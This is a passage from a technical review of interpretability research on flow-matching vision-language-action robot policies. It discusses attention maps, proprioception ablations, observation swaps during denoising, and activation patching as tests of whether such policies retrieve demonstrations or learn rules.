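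Even with the right baseline, a token can receive a large share of attention for a trivial reason, such as its position. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a π0.5 policy for RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Earlier work had found that the first and last action tokens attract extra attention, and had used them to decide how many actions to execute before running the policy again. The new study kept the tokens' contents fixed and changed only the code that marks their positions. In the first layer, at the start of denoising, removing the position code reduced the two tokens' share from 7.2% to exactly the uniform 4.0%. When two middle tokens were given the first and last positions instead, they attracted 7.0%, so the extra attention in that layer was due to position alone.

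In many layers, the token that receives the most attention is a marker at the beginning of the prompt. In the second layer, it receives 78.0% of the action tokens' attention, compared with 11.2% for the language tokens and 1.2% for the images. But a token's contribution is the product $A_{ij}v_j$, which depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. The marker's value vector has a length of 0.73, while the typical lengths are 6.19 for language and 12.50 for images. Multiplying share by length gives about 0.57 for the marker, 0.69 for language and 0.15 for images. The marker may therefore contribute less than the language tokens despite receiving seven times as much attention, though this comparison is rough because values that point in different directions partly cancel.

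To test whether the marker carries information about the scene, Zheng and colleagues replaced its value with one from another task. The policy succeeded in 107 of 250 rollouts both before and after the replacement. Setting the value to zero changed the actions considerably and raised successes to 140. A repeat of this test gave a smaller gain, from 114 to 129, and the cause is unknown. The marker therefore acts much like a constant that the network adds in every scene, so the 78% is almost no evidence of how the policy uses its observation.

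Attention was also a poor guide to which action tokens matter. Zheng and colleagues replaced the value directions of the first and last action tokens with those from another observation, which lowered success by 3 to 7 points. Doing the same to two tokens near the start of the chunk lowered it by 28.4 points. The difference may be partly because the robot executes only the first five actions of each chunk, so it never executes the last one.

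### When low attention matters, and when attention isn't needed

Small attention weights can mislead just as large ones can. Yang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *LiLa-WAM*, built a policy that predicts both a movement and how the scene will look afterwards. Its visual tokens, task token, state tokens and noisy actions can all attend to one another. The visual tokens attended only weakly to the action tokens at every denoising step, but blocking this attention lowered average success on ten simulated tasks from 70.0% to 64.8%.

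This can happen partly because a small weight applies again in each of 12 layers and ten denoising steps. The evidence is modest, though. If each task had 50 rollouts, as in the main evaluation, the scores correspond to 350 and 324 successes, a gap that chance alone could occasionally produce. The blocked links also run from actions to images, the opposite direction to those in a typical attention map. The result is a reason not to dismiss low weights, but it doesn't measure how much the actions depend on the images.

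*MambaAct* removed token-by-token attention from the action expert entirely. A small module condenses the output of π0.5's backbone into 64 summary tokens and averages them into one vector of 512 numbers. As in the convolutional diffusion policy, this vector scales and shifts the action expert's features. The success rate on LIBERO did not fall, and on LIBERO-Plus it was 79.7%, compared with 78.7% for π0.5. In scenes with an altered object layout, both policies scored 86.4%, so the single vector evidently preserves enough information about where objects are.

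The attention in π0.5 may still affect its actions. The backbone could adapt to the new action expert during fine-tuning, and the module that condenses the backbone's output still uses some attention. In the paper's comparison, versions without cross-attention scored higher than those with it, but they also had larger action experts (about 30 million parameters against 17 to 18 million), so their higher scores can't be attributed to the conditioning alone.

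MambaAct allows a cleaner test of the retrieval account because everything its action expert receives about the observation passes through the 512 numbers. A researcher could use that vector as the key for a k-NN policy without choosing a layer or combining several inputs. Both steps were weak points of the lookups that Grachev and colleagues ran on VLA backbones. If the k-NN policy's action chunks differed from MambaAct's, the action expert would have to be doing something other than averaging neighbours by plain distance in its input.

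### Attention over the denoising steps

Yang and colleagues also tracked attention at each of LiLa-WAM's ten denoising steps on a stapler-pressing task. The action tokens attended strongly to the visual tokens in the early steps and less strongly later. They suggest that the policy first gathers context and then refines the movement. However, they averaged the weights over all layers and show the trend for only one task.

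In π0.5, Zheng and colleagues found that attention within the action chunk changes too. In layer 12, the first and last action tokens together received 13.3% of the attention at the first step, 15.7% at the sixth and 10.1% at the last. A map from a single step can therefore be unrepresentative, and averaging over all steps hides these changes.

A decline in attention to images during denoising is compatible with both retrieval and learned computation. The closed-form denoiser relies on the observation most at the start, and a network that computed the reach by a rule could also use the image early to locate the cup, then rely on an action chunk that already points towards it. An image that receives little attention at the last step may therefore still have determined the movement. Measuring that influence requires changing the observation partway through denoising.

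### Removing or corrupting proprioception

As in the cup experiment, a policy could use the arm's pose alone as a retrieval key. To find out how much policies rely on proprioception, researchers have removed the robot's state from the input or falsified it, with very different results.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with and without the state input, starting from the same checkpoint, and compared the versions on 45 RoboCasa tasks. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) set the state input of a π0 policy to zero, both on a real robot that picked up cups and on LIBERO. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) falsified only the hand pose reported to the policy and left the arm's movements intact. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small flow-matching policy without the state. The table gives success rates in percent. The *Let It Be Simple* figures with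 correct state are for its standard ten-step policy.

| Test | Correct state | State removed or false |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, π0.5 retrained without state (best version with state) | 57.7 | 54.6 |
| Li and colleagues, π0 on a real robot, state set to zero | 70 | 40 |
| Li and colleagues, π0 on LIBERO, state set to zero | 94.2 | 90.5 |
| Cui and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, pose fully corrupted | 97.0 | 97.0 |
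| Cui and colleagues, X-VLA on LIBERO, errors of about 5 cm and 8° | 97.6 | 77.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, small policy on LIBERO-Object | 96.2 | 18.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, small policy on LIBERO-Long | 80.8 | 2.0 |

The benchmark can't explain this range, because LIBERO appears at both ends of it. Two of the VLAs that Cui and colleagues tested, NORA and MolmoAct, never receive the state and still succeed in about 84% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts. For these models, as for Grachev and colleagues' lookup, the camera images are usually enough. Chen and colleagues' policy apparently either extracted too little from the images or used them in a way that failed during rollouts.

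Offline tests of the same policy can also mislead. On recorded demonstrations, the version without proprioceptive state predicted the actions as well as the full policy did, so a researcher who tested only on those recordings would have wrongly concluded that the policy didn't need the state.

Cui and colleagues think X-VLA is sensitive because it uses absolute hand positions, which it has to anchor to the reported pose. They found that π0.5's success rate barely fell. With identical images and a falsified pose, its first action changed by 0.019, no more than it changes from the policy's random noise alone. A policy that received no state would give the same result, so the test doesn't establish that this checkpoint reads the state. Their pooled result for eight models has the same problem. It was 93.1% with moderate noise and 93.2% without, but the eight include NORA and MolmoAct, which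 the noise could not affect.

Setting an input to zero is harder to interpret than retraining without it, because zero is still a reading, possibly one the policy never saw in training. The drop from 70% to 40% on the real robot may therefore reflect both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training each version separately. They found that adding the current state gained only 1 to 3 points, depending on how it entered the network, and even the largest gain was barely statistically significant. A history of eight states helped more on longer tasks, where success was 39.0% when the history went directly to the action expert and 28.4% without state.

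Attention and intervention agreed better in SmolVLA. Among the image, language and state tokens, its action tokens attended most to the state token. Removing that token's value changed the actions strongly, and replacing it with the value from another observation changed them about as much as drawing new noise did. Unlike the marker in π0.5, the state token carries information about the observation. However, Zheng and colleagues tested SmolVLA on only four artificial observations and never ran it in a rollout.

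### Acting as if the grasp had succeeded

Over-reliance on proprioception shows most clearly when the state and the images disagree. Li and colleagues closed the real robot's gripper too early, near the cup but not around it. The gripper reading then resembled a successful grasp, while the cameras showed the cup outside the gripper. In 46 of 50 trials, π0 continued towards the goal without the cup. With the state set to zero, it did so in 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

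Retrieval and learned computation can both explain the 46 trials. In demonstrations, a closed gripper next to a cup almost always holds the cup, so a lookup whose key weights the gripper reading heavily would retrieve the carrying part of a demonstration. A learned rule for moving to the goal once the gripper is closed would produce the same mistake. Comparing the empty-handed movement with the recordings would better distinguish the two, especially with the goal in a new place, where copying would take the hand to a demonstrated goal instead of the new one.

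*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of this failure, *state hallucination*. For example, the policy closes its gripper on air, then moves and opens it as if carrying and releasing an object. This happened in 70% of OpenVLA's rollouts on selected LIBERO-Plus scenes and in 40% of π0.5's on RoboCasa tasks. In attention maps from shortly before such events, the action tokens attended less to the gripper and the target object, and more to the background, than in successful rollouts.

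Lee and colleagues use "state" to mean the physical relation between robot and object, such as whether the gripper holds the cup, rather than the robot's proprioceptive readings. The original OpenVLA receives one image and an instruction but no proprioception, so a false gripper reading can't explain its mistake. A policy can evidently make this mistake from images alone, for instance because a closed gripper above a table looks much the same with and without a small object in it.

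The attention maps also don't establish what causes failure. Lee and colleagues show representative rollouts instead of measuring attention across all of them. Attention may have drifted to the background because the arm was already in an unusual position, in which case the drift would be a symptom of the coming failure rather than its cause.

### A lookup over tokens is not a lookup over demonstrations

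Attention can look like direct evidence for the retrieval account, because it compares a query with keys and returns a weighted average of values. The resemblance to the closed-form denoiser is mathematically close. Expanding the squared distance in the denoiser's observation term gives

$$-\frac{\|z-z_i\|^2}{2h^2}=\frac{z\cdot z_i}{h^2}-\frac{\|z\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}{2h^2}$$

If all the stored keys $z_i$ have the same length, the last term is the same for every demonstration and cancels in the softmax. The remaining expression has exactly the form of attention, with $h^2$ in place of $\sqrt{d}$.

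The difference is in what the keys belong to. In the closed-form denoiser, each key belongs to a stored demonstration. In an action expert, each key belongs to a token of the current input, such as an image patch, a word or a noisy action. No column of the attention map stands for demonstration 17. The demonstrations affect the policy only through the weights they shaped during training. (Policies that receive retrieved demonstrations as extra input, such as the VLA that Liu and colleagues tested, are an exception.)

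Some attention in an action expert hardly depends on content. Zheng and colleagues replaced the attention among π0.5's action tokens with a fixed pattern for each layer and head, leaving attention to the observation unchanged. The weights in this pattern depended only on how far apart two actions were in the chunk. On three tasks, the policy succeeded in 64 of 150 rollouts, compared with 58 before the change. Spreading the same attention evenly over the chunk reduced the number of successes to 6. On these tasks, the action tokens needed a particular attention pattern, but it didn't have to adapt to the scene. The fixed pattern worked less well on two other tasks.

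Even a perfect attention map can't establish whether a network follows a rule or copies a demonstration. In the example with cups demonstrated at 0 and 10 cm, suppose two networks are given a cup at 4 cm. In both, the action tokens attend to the same image patch with the same weights and get the cup's position from it. In its later layers, one network uses that position directly and reaches to 4 cm. The other rounds it to the nearest demonstrated position and reaches to 0 cm.

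A researcher can use an attention map to find candidates for the retrieval key. If the action tokens attend mostly to the patches around the cup, the cup's position is a reasonable first guess, and if they attend mostly to the tablecloth, its colour or pattern is worth testing. The researcher then has to change that input, or the activations that carry it, and see whether the movement changes.

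## Following the observation's influence across denoising steps

A researcher could find out when the movement is settled by changing the observation partway through denoising. An attention map can show that an action expert reads the image early in denoising, but not when the movement is settled. If the policy retrieves the way the closed-form denoiser does, theory predicts when the change stops having any effect.

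### When the half-finished action outweighs the observation

The closed-form denoiser weights each demonstration by how well its key matches the observation and how well its action chunk fits the current noisy chunk. Suppose two demonstrations have actions −1 and +1, and their retrieval keys are three bandwidths apart. If the observation matches one key exactly, the key match multiplies that demonstration's weight relative to the other's by $e^{3^2/2} = e^{4.5} \approx 90$ at every denoising time.

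The action term grows during denoising. Suppose the policy starts from zero noise with the observation of the first demonstration, so that the sample $x$ moves along the line $x = -t$ towards −1. The action term then favours the first demonstration by

$$\frac{(x-t)^2-(x+t)^2}{2(1-t)^2}=\frac{2t^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

If the observation is switched to the second demonstration at $t=0.5$, the half-finished action favours the first demonstration by 2 and the new observation favours the second by 4.5. The second gets about 92% of the weight, and the sample reverses direction and ends at +1. At $t=0.8$, the half-finished action favours the first by 32 and the new observation still favours the second by only 4.5, so the switch has almost no effect. The two terms are equal at $t=0.6$.

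The last point at which the finished action can still be changed comes slightly earlier, at about $t=0.56$. A sample at the balance point moves towards the midpoint, 0, but the action term strengthens faster than the sample can move, so the sample returns to −1. Starting noise one standard deviation towards +1 moves the balance to $t=0.68$, and one standard deviation the other way moves it to $t=0.52$.

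In general, the terms balance when $t/(1-t)$ equals the distance between the keys, in bandwidths, divided by the distance between the action chunks. Real chunks contain many numbers, so they can be far apart. Two chunks of 50 actions with 7 numbers each, all differing by 0.5, are 9.4 apart, and with the same keys the terms balance at $t=0.24$. With the original two actions and keys 30 bandwidths apart, they balance at $t=0.94$. A defender of retrieval could therefore choose a bandwidth to fit any single measured time. But once the bandwidth is fixed using one pair of scenes, the formula predicts the time for every other pair.

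### A learned rule can also stop responding

A late switch may fail even if the policy has learned a rule. Suppose the policy has learned that demonstrators' actions have mean $f(o)$ and standard deviation $s$. Its best estimate of the finished action is a weighted average of $f(o)$ and the action implied by the sample, $x/t$. The weights are proportional to $1/s^2$ and $t^2/(1-t)^2$, so with $s = 2/3$ they are equal at $t=0.6$, as in the retrieval example.

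What differs is how the output changes. If the observation switches at time $t$ from one that calls for $f$ to one that calls for $f'$, and the starting noise is zero, the policy with the rule ends at

$$a = f' + \frac{s\,t}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+s^2t^2}}\,(f-f')$$

These are the final actions after a switch from −1 to +1 at different times:

| Policy | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
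| Retrieval, keys 3 bandwidths apart | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Retrieval, keys 30 bandwidths apart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule, s = 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.19 | −0.11 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Rule, s = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

A policy that retrieves flips from one recorded action to the other, while a policy that has learned a rule passes through actions that nobody demonstrated. The flip happens at different denoising steps for different starting noise, so each seed needs its own plot, because averaging over seeds would blur the flips into a gradual curve. A flip doesn't prove retrieval, because a policy that had learned two valid routes round an obstacle would also commit to one of them early.

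### Swapping the observation in a trained policy

π0.5 would be a convenient policy for this experiment because it reuses the backbone's keys and values at every step. A researcher would choose two observations that give clearly different chunks from the same noise and save the keys and values for both. The policy would denoise with the first set for some steps and finish with the second. Repeating this with the swap at each step would show how the final chunk depends on the time of the swap. In π0, proprioception goes directly to the action expert, so the researcher could swap it separately and time its influence too. GR00T N1.7's four default steps leave only three places for a swap.

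A weakness of the experiment is that a final chunk suited to neither scene might result only from the unfamiliar input. Training never pairs a scene with a half-finished chunk for a conflicting scene, and Song and colleagues found that image networks depart from the closed-form denoiser on inputs away from noised training examples.

Nobody seems to have published this test with two conflicting scenes. Several groups change the observation during denoising, mostly to make robots react faster. *WAMachine* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the proposed test. It uses policies that predict future camera images as well as actions. While the robot is still moving, the system starts denoising the next chunk using the predicted images, then continues with the real ones.

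To see whether this was safe, they denoised the same noise separately under the predicted and the real observation. In a model called Cosmos Policy, the noisy actions differed by less than 2% on average through the fourth stage of denoising, then diverged sharply by the final stage. The noise level at the fourth stage corresponds to only $t=0.2$. Two straight paths from the same noise to different actions are separated by $t$ times the difference between the actions, so four fifths of any difference has yet to appear. The small early gap is therefore weak evidence that the observation has little influence early on, which would contradict the closed-form prediction. Comparing the predicted velocities would show much earlier whether the observations were making the samples diverge.

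The system keeps the partial result only if the predicted images and robot state are close to the real ones. In one rollout, it accepted a result with an error score of 0.08 and rejected one with a score of 0.30 after a wrong prediction of the gripper's position. On LIBERO, one model succeeded in 98.15% of rollouts with all of the paper's speed-ups and 98.60% without them. Swapping between similar observations therefore seems to do little harm, but the check discards the conflicting pairs that could distinguish retrieval from learned computation.

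*VLA-Rolling* (2026) describes a related test on recorded demonstrations. The policy generated an action chunk from an old observation, then denoised under a newer observation, starting from the unused end of that chunk. Four denoising steps for π0.5, or six for SmolVLA, gave a better prediction than ten steps from pure noise, though more steps did not always help.

Other groups have trained the late steps to use new observations. *REACT* (2026) retrains π0.5 to keep 50 future actions in five blocks at different stages of denoising. At each update, every block gets one denoising step under the newest observation, the robot executes the finished block, and a block of fresh noise joins the end. Each action is therefore denoised under five successive observations before the robot executes it. On seven simulated two-arm tasks, average success rose from 37.4% to 49.7%. A π0.5 policy that started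 again from noise after every ten actions reached only 33.7%, so newer observations alone don't explain the gain. The modified training might explain it, since every example covers five noise levels.

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Catch Me If You Can*, replaced the last denoising step of a GR00T policy with a small module that receives the newest camera image before each action. On three simulated tasks with moving targets, average success rose from 27.5% to 85.0%. Evidently, a new observation can still improve a nearly finished action. But they trained the module to make such corrections, so we can't tell from this result how much GR00T's original last step depends on the image.

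### Whether the noise chooses between actions

The starting noise could also determine the movement. He and colleagues attributed the randomness of their cup policy to small variations in which recording it recalls. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, found little sign of such variation. Their study, presented at ICLR 2026, compares flow-matching policies with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, with inputs ranging from object positions to images and instructions.

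For a fair comparison, flow matching and regression used the same networks. The regression policy received zero in place of the noise and output the action in one step. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that need high precision, such as Tool-Hang. The choice of network usually mattered more than the choice between flow matching and regression.

The researchers then looked for separate clusters of actions in situations where several actions seem reasonable, including a pusher on the symmetry axis of the T-shaped block, a kitchen with several possible first subtasks, and a tool just before insertion. They sampled many actions for each observation, changing only the noise. The samples formed a single cluster, and on Push-T all of them went to the same side of the block. This conflicts with the result of Chi and colleagues, whose policy went around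 both sides equally often. The two teams may have tested different pusher positions, but neither result is enough to establish why they differ.

They also ran whole rollouts with different ways of choosing the action. One version always started from zero noise, and another executed the mean of 64 samples:

| Action executed | Tool-Hang | Push-T | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from random noise | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
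| One sample from zero noise | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Mean of 64 samples | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

If the noise often determined which of several distant recordings the policy copied, the mean of the samples would be a movement between them and should frequently fail. The small drops make that unlikely on these tasks, though a few ambiguous moments could go unnoticed if the robot recovers with its next chunk. The results don't rule out copying, because a policy that always retrieved the same recording for a given observation would also produce one cluster, and its mean would be as good as a single sample.

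Deterministic policies can also produce varied behaviour. Across 1,000 kitchen rollouts, they completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as the flow policy did. Small differences in the observation were enough to send the robot to a different subtask.

To remove any remaining randomness from the demonstrations, Pan and colleagues collected new Tool-Hang data with a flow policy that always started from zero noise. Flow matching still beat regression, 0.72 to 0.64, a smaller gap than the 0.78 to 0.58 on the human data. At least part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than representing several valid actions.

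### A policy with two steps

Pan and colleagues traced much of this advantage to the repeated computation, with a policy that denoises only twice. During training, the network $\pi$ learns to predict the recorded action $a$ both from nothing but the observation and from a nearly finished action with a little noise $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\|^2\Big]$$

At run time, the first step produces a draft $\hat a_0$ with the noise set to zero. The second step takes $0.9\,\hat a_0$, the observation and the time 0.9, and outputs the final action. The procedure is deterministic, and squared error trains each step to predict an average, so this policy can't represent several alternative actions for one observation.

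It still performs about as well as flow matching. With π0 fine-tuned on all of LIBERO, it succeeded in 82.2% of rollouts on LIBERO-10 (the Long suite), compared with 81.6% for flow matching with ten steps and 78.0% for regression. The effect of the number of steps is clearer on Tool-Hang. The table gives success rates for a convolutional network:

| Policy | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 9 steps |
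|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.46 | – | – | – |
| Regression with noise as input | 0.54 | – | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Two steps, trained without noise | 0.31 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Two-step policy | 0.50 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Flow matching | 0.32 | – | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Adding noise or a second step alone helped little or not at all, but adding both helped. Pan and colleagues suggest that the second step learns from the noise to correct imperfect drafts. In another comparison, on the same task but averaged over three networks, success fell from 0.80 to 0.42 when they stopped training the first step to predict the action.

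The closed-form denoiser alone doesn't explain these gains. If a network had perfectly memorised one action for an observation, the first step would output it and leave nothing for the second to correct. The second step must therefore help where the first step's draft is imperfect, for example in states the robot reaches after a small error. It could do this by pulling the draft onto a recorded chunk or by adjusting it with a learned rule.

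The two-step policy would also simplify the observation swap, which could only happen between the two steps. At $t=0.9$ in the earlier example, the exponent favouring the draft's own demonstration is 162, against 4.5 for the new observation. A second step that worked like that denoiser would therefore keep the same demonstration. If the final action moved substantially towards the new scene, the policy would have to be using a much narrower retrieval key or some other computation.

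### Manifold adherence

Pan and colleagues call the benefit of the extra steps *manifold adherence*, by which they mean that the policy's actions stay plausible in unfamiliar states. To measure it, they disturb a demonstrated action slightly and let the simulator carry the robot to a nearby state. They find the $k$ training states closest to it and put their actions into the columns of a matrix $A$. The error of the policy's action $a$ is its distance from anything that a linear combination of those columns can produce:

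$$\min_c \|a-Ac\|_2$$

On Tool-Hang, flow matching and the two-step policy had lower reported error than regression, although all three predicted held-out demonstrations about equally well. The results are averaged over only 32 states and three networks, so this evidence is preliminary.

An error of zero on this measure doesn't show that a policy is copying, because the coefficients in $c$ can be negative and needn't add up to one, unlike the weights in neighbour mixing. In the two-cup example, the extrapolating rule reaches 14 cm, which is 1.4 times the demonstrated reach of 10 cm, so its error is zero, the same as for a policy that copies.

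For a transformer policy on Tool-Hang, increasing the number of denoising steps from one to nine raised the success rate from 6% to 68%, but lowered prediction error on held-out demonstrations only from 0.093 to 0.089. Pan and colleagues suspect that the extra steps move the action back towards plausible actions, but they say that no known mechanism explains why flow matching should do this better than regression.

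The policy might retrieve recorded chunks, as the closed-form denoiser does when it pulls every sample onto one in its late steps. Researchers could test this by measuring, after each step, how far the sample is from the nearest recorded chunk and from the space spanned by the neighbours' actions. If the policy copies, the distance to the nearest chunk should shrink almost to zero. If it mixes neighbours or applies a rule, the sample could approach that space while staying far from any recorded chunk.

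### The nearest-neighbour test

In an appendix, Pan and colleagues tested the idea that such policies are lookup tables. They ran VINN, Pari and colleagues' k-NN policy, on Tool-Hang. It took object and gripper positions as input and averaged the actions of the five nearest neighbours. It succeeded in 12% of attempts with chunks of 16 actions, and in 4% or fewer with chunks of 1, 8 or 32. They conclude that a lookup can't explain success on tasks this precise, though it might explain success on simpler ones such as Can.

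The result is evidence against averaging by plain distance between positions. It doesn't rule out a lookup with a learned key, and Mishra and Manchester's closed-form policy did somewhat better on the same task with the same kind of input. That policy did poorly on Can, which casts doubt on whether Can is an easy case for a lookup. Pan and colleagues didn't run VINN on Can.

The same appendix gives a reason for measuring manifold adherence with neighbours: correct actions should lie near the space spanned by the neighbours' actions, even when a combination of those actions fails at the task. This is a reasonable approximation, but the measure then depends on how well plain distance selects the neighbours.

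### Reconciling this with the cup experiment

Pan and colleagues think they found no separate groups of actions because demonstrations are sparse compared with the variety of possible observations. Two demonstrations rarely show different actions for nearly the same observation, so the network can learn a single action for each observation and switch quickly between actions as the observation changes. He and colleagues had only one demonstration per cup position, so by this argument their policy should also show little randomness.

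The position of the cup may explain the difference. Suppose a policy copies from demonstrations at 0 and 10 cm with a bandwidth of 1 cm. With the cup exactly halfway, the policy is equally likely to follow either demonstration, depending on the noise. But with the cup half a centimetre to one side, the nearer demonstration gets more than 99% of the weight, so the choice would be random only within a strip about 1 cm wide. He and colleagues deliberately placed a cup in the middle of four demonstrated positions, whereas the network need not switch at a symmetrical position on Push-T.

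The variation they saw might also come from differences between camera images. Near a switching point, slight image noise or a tiny movement of the arm could make the policy select a different recording, even if it ignored its starting noise. Researchers could separate the two causes by running the cup policy on one fixed observation with many starting-noise seeds, then on many camera frames of the same scene with one seed. If the output changed only in the second test, both groups' findings could be right.

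The tasks also differ. Copying a nearby grasp may be good enough for picking up a cup, but inserting a tool requires much greater accuracy, so a result from one task may not apply to the other.

### Starting from a retrieved chunk

If a trained policy outputs the action chunk of the nearest demonstration, giving it that chunk should not harm its performance. Odonchimed, Matsushima and colleagues (2025) tried this to save denoising steps in *Retrieve-Augmented Generation for Speeding up Diffusion Policy without Additional Training*. For each observation, their method finds the nearest demonstration, adds an intermediate amount of noise to its chunk, and has the policy complete the remaining steps. All their experiments used object and robot positions instead of images.

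They also tried a variant for a policy trained with a different noise schedule. It adds the full starting noise to the retrieved chunk and takes fewer, larger steps. The table gives the percentage of the original policy's success that remained on average over four simulated tasks:

| Policy and starting point | 4 times fewer steps | 10 times fewer | 20 times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy, pure noise | 100 | 61 | 16 |
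| Standard policy, retrieved chunk with some noise | 73 | 69 | 64 |
| Other schedule, pure noise | 96 | 92 | 80 |
| Other schedule, retrieved chunk with full noise | 103 | 96 | 82 |

With very few steps, the standard policy does much better starting from a retrieved chunk than from pure noise. But the first column is more informative about how the policy works. The policy kept its full success rate with only a quarter of its steps when it started from noise, but lost 27% when it started from a retrieved chunk, even though it received the correct observation at every remaining step. The late steps evidently did not correct an unsuitable start.

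This is the closest evidence so far for the predicted loss of influence late in denoising, though a rule with enough variation around it would have the same effect. It also suggests that the policy doesn't normally output the chunk this search finds. But a policy that copied with a better key than the search could still have produced the result, because the search would sometimes have started it from the wrong recording.

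The variant gained only 2 to 7 percentage points over pure noise. Full noise hides most of the retrieved chunk, so the observation can still determine the action over nearly the whole denoising process.

### What skipped steps imply

Some policies can skip most of their late steps. *AdaVLA* (Han, Han and Yi, 2026) compares the velocity at the current point with the velocity halfway to the end. If the two are similar, the path is nearly straight, and the policy jumps directly to the finished chunk. With π0.5 on LIBERO, the full method nearly halved computing time on a small robot computer, and average success was 99.45%, compared with 98.65% for the original. The method also removes parts of the backbone's computation at run time, so only part of the saving came from skipped steps.

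In the closed-form denoiser, the path is straight if one action has all the weight. The velocity is then $(a-x)/(1-t)$, which stays constant along the path, so one step is enough. If −1 and +1 are equally likely and the starting noise is 0.5, the velocity is −0.5 at first, towards the midpoint of the two actions. Following it to $t=0.5$ brings the sample to 0.25, where the velocity is +0.42, towards +1. The two velocities differ by more than twice the size of the later one, so the method would take further steps.

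Nearly straight paths therefore suggest that the observation determines the action almost from the start of denoising. This is consistent with both retrieval with a narrow key and a rule with little variation. A researcher could use the same measurement to find observations that leave several actions possible, which would be good candidates for a swap experiment.

Other tasks do need more than one step from noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *OSWAM* that cutting an existing policy to one step lowered its performance by 20% on a driving benchmark and by 40% on a robot benchmark. Their own policy needs only one step because it starts from a draft action, produced by another part of the network, with some noise added. As in the two-step policy, much of the computation goes into producing the draft.

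*Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that starts from an encoding of the robot's own recent actions instead of noise and can generate a chunk in a single step. This starting point already contains information about the movement in progress. Swapping only the camera images would leave that information in place, so a researcher would have to swap the starting point too.

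## Intervening on the action expert's activations

Swapping the observation partway through denoising simultaneously changes everything the action expert receives. To find out which layer carries which information, a researcher can instead change activations inside the network while it runs.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

*Activation patching* starts from two runs that differ in one respect, such as the wording of the instruction. The researcher saves the activations from the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run with the activation at one layer, $a_\ell$, set to its clean value. With the flow-matching loss $\mathcal{L}$ as the score, the effect of that layer is

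$$P(\ell)=\mathcal{L}\big(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big)-\mathcal{L}^{\text{corrupt}}$$

A negative value means restoring the activation brought the prediction closer to the demonstrated action, so the layer carries information that the corruption damaged.

Every layer and position needs its own run, which is slow in a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, using the gradient of the loss in the corrupted run:

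$$\hat P(\ell)=\big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\cdot\nabla_{a_\ell}\mathcal{L}^{\text{corrupt}}$$

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the corrupted activation and the clean one. Suppose the correct velocity is 1.6, and the network outputs the activation as its velocity if the activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The clean activation is 1.5 and the corrupted one is 0.5. Patching in the clean activation lowers the squared error from 1.21 to 0.01, an effect of −1.20. The gradient at 0.5 is −2.2 and the activation changes by 1, so attribution patching gives −2.2, nearly twice the true effect.

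If the corrupted activation is −0.5, the output is 0 and patching lowers the error from 2.56 to 0.01. But a small change to the activation would leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching gives an estimated effect of zero.

### Which layers respond to a corrupted instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They drew 10,000 moments at random from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO-10, the Long suite, and corrupted the instruction in five ways:

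- **Synonym:** "mug" becomes "cup".
- **More general word:** "mug" becomes "drinking vessel".
- **Reversed direction:** "left" becomes "right".
- **Absent object:** the instruction names something that isn't in the scene, such as a trombone.
- **Empty instruction.**

In both models, reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers, especially layer 1 in π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T. Across all five corruptions, GR00T's effects were concentrated in roughly the first third of its 32 layers and followed the alternation of cross-attention and self-attention. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and again after layer 12. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and architecture as a hypothesis, because the models differ in more than how they connect to the backbone. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect,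 about the same in GR00T as using a synonym.

These layer maps come from attribution patching, which the researchers checked by patching a selection of layers directly. In GR00T, the estimates correlated closely with the true effects (r = 0.946), but in π0.5 the two were almost unrelated (r = 0.089). When the instruction had a reversed direction, the estimates for layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5 were close to zero, although patching changed the loss by as much as 0.35. This resembles the second case in the example above, and Wulff and Cangelosi also suspect a threshold or saturation. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so π0.5's layer map is unreliable except at the layers the researchers patched directly.

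The signs of the effects are also confusing. By the printed formula, a negative value means that the clean activation lowered the loss. But the paper says that negative values in late layers may mean the corrupted instruction helped, which would require the opposite sign. The sizes of the effects are safer to use than their signs.

A larger limitation is that the score measures distance from the demonstration. Suppose the original instruction asks for the plate on the left and the corrupted one asks for the plate on the right. A policy that follows the new instruction gets a high loss, and so does one that reaches for neither plate. As Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge, their results establish that language influences the action, but not that the model interprets the language correctly. They also left the images and proprioception unchanged, so we can't tell from these results which layers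 carry the position of a cup.

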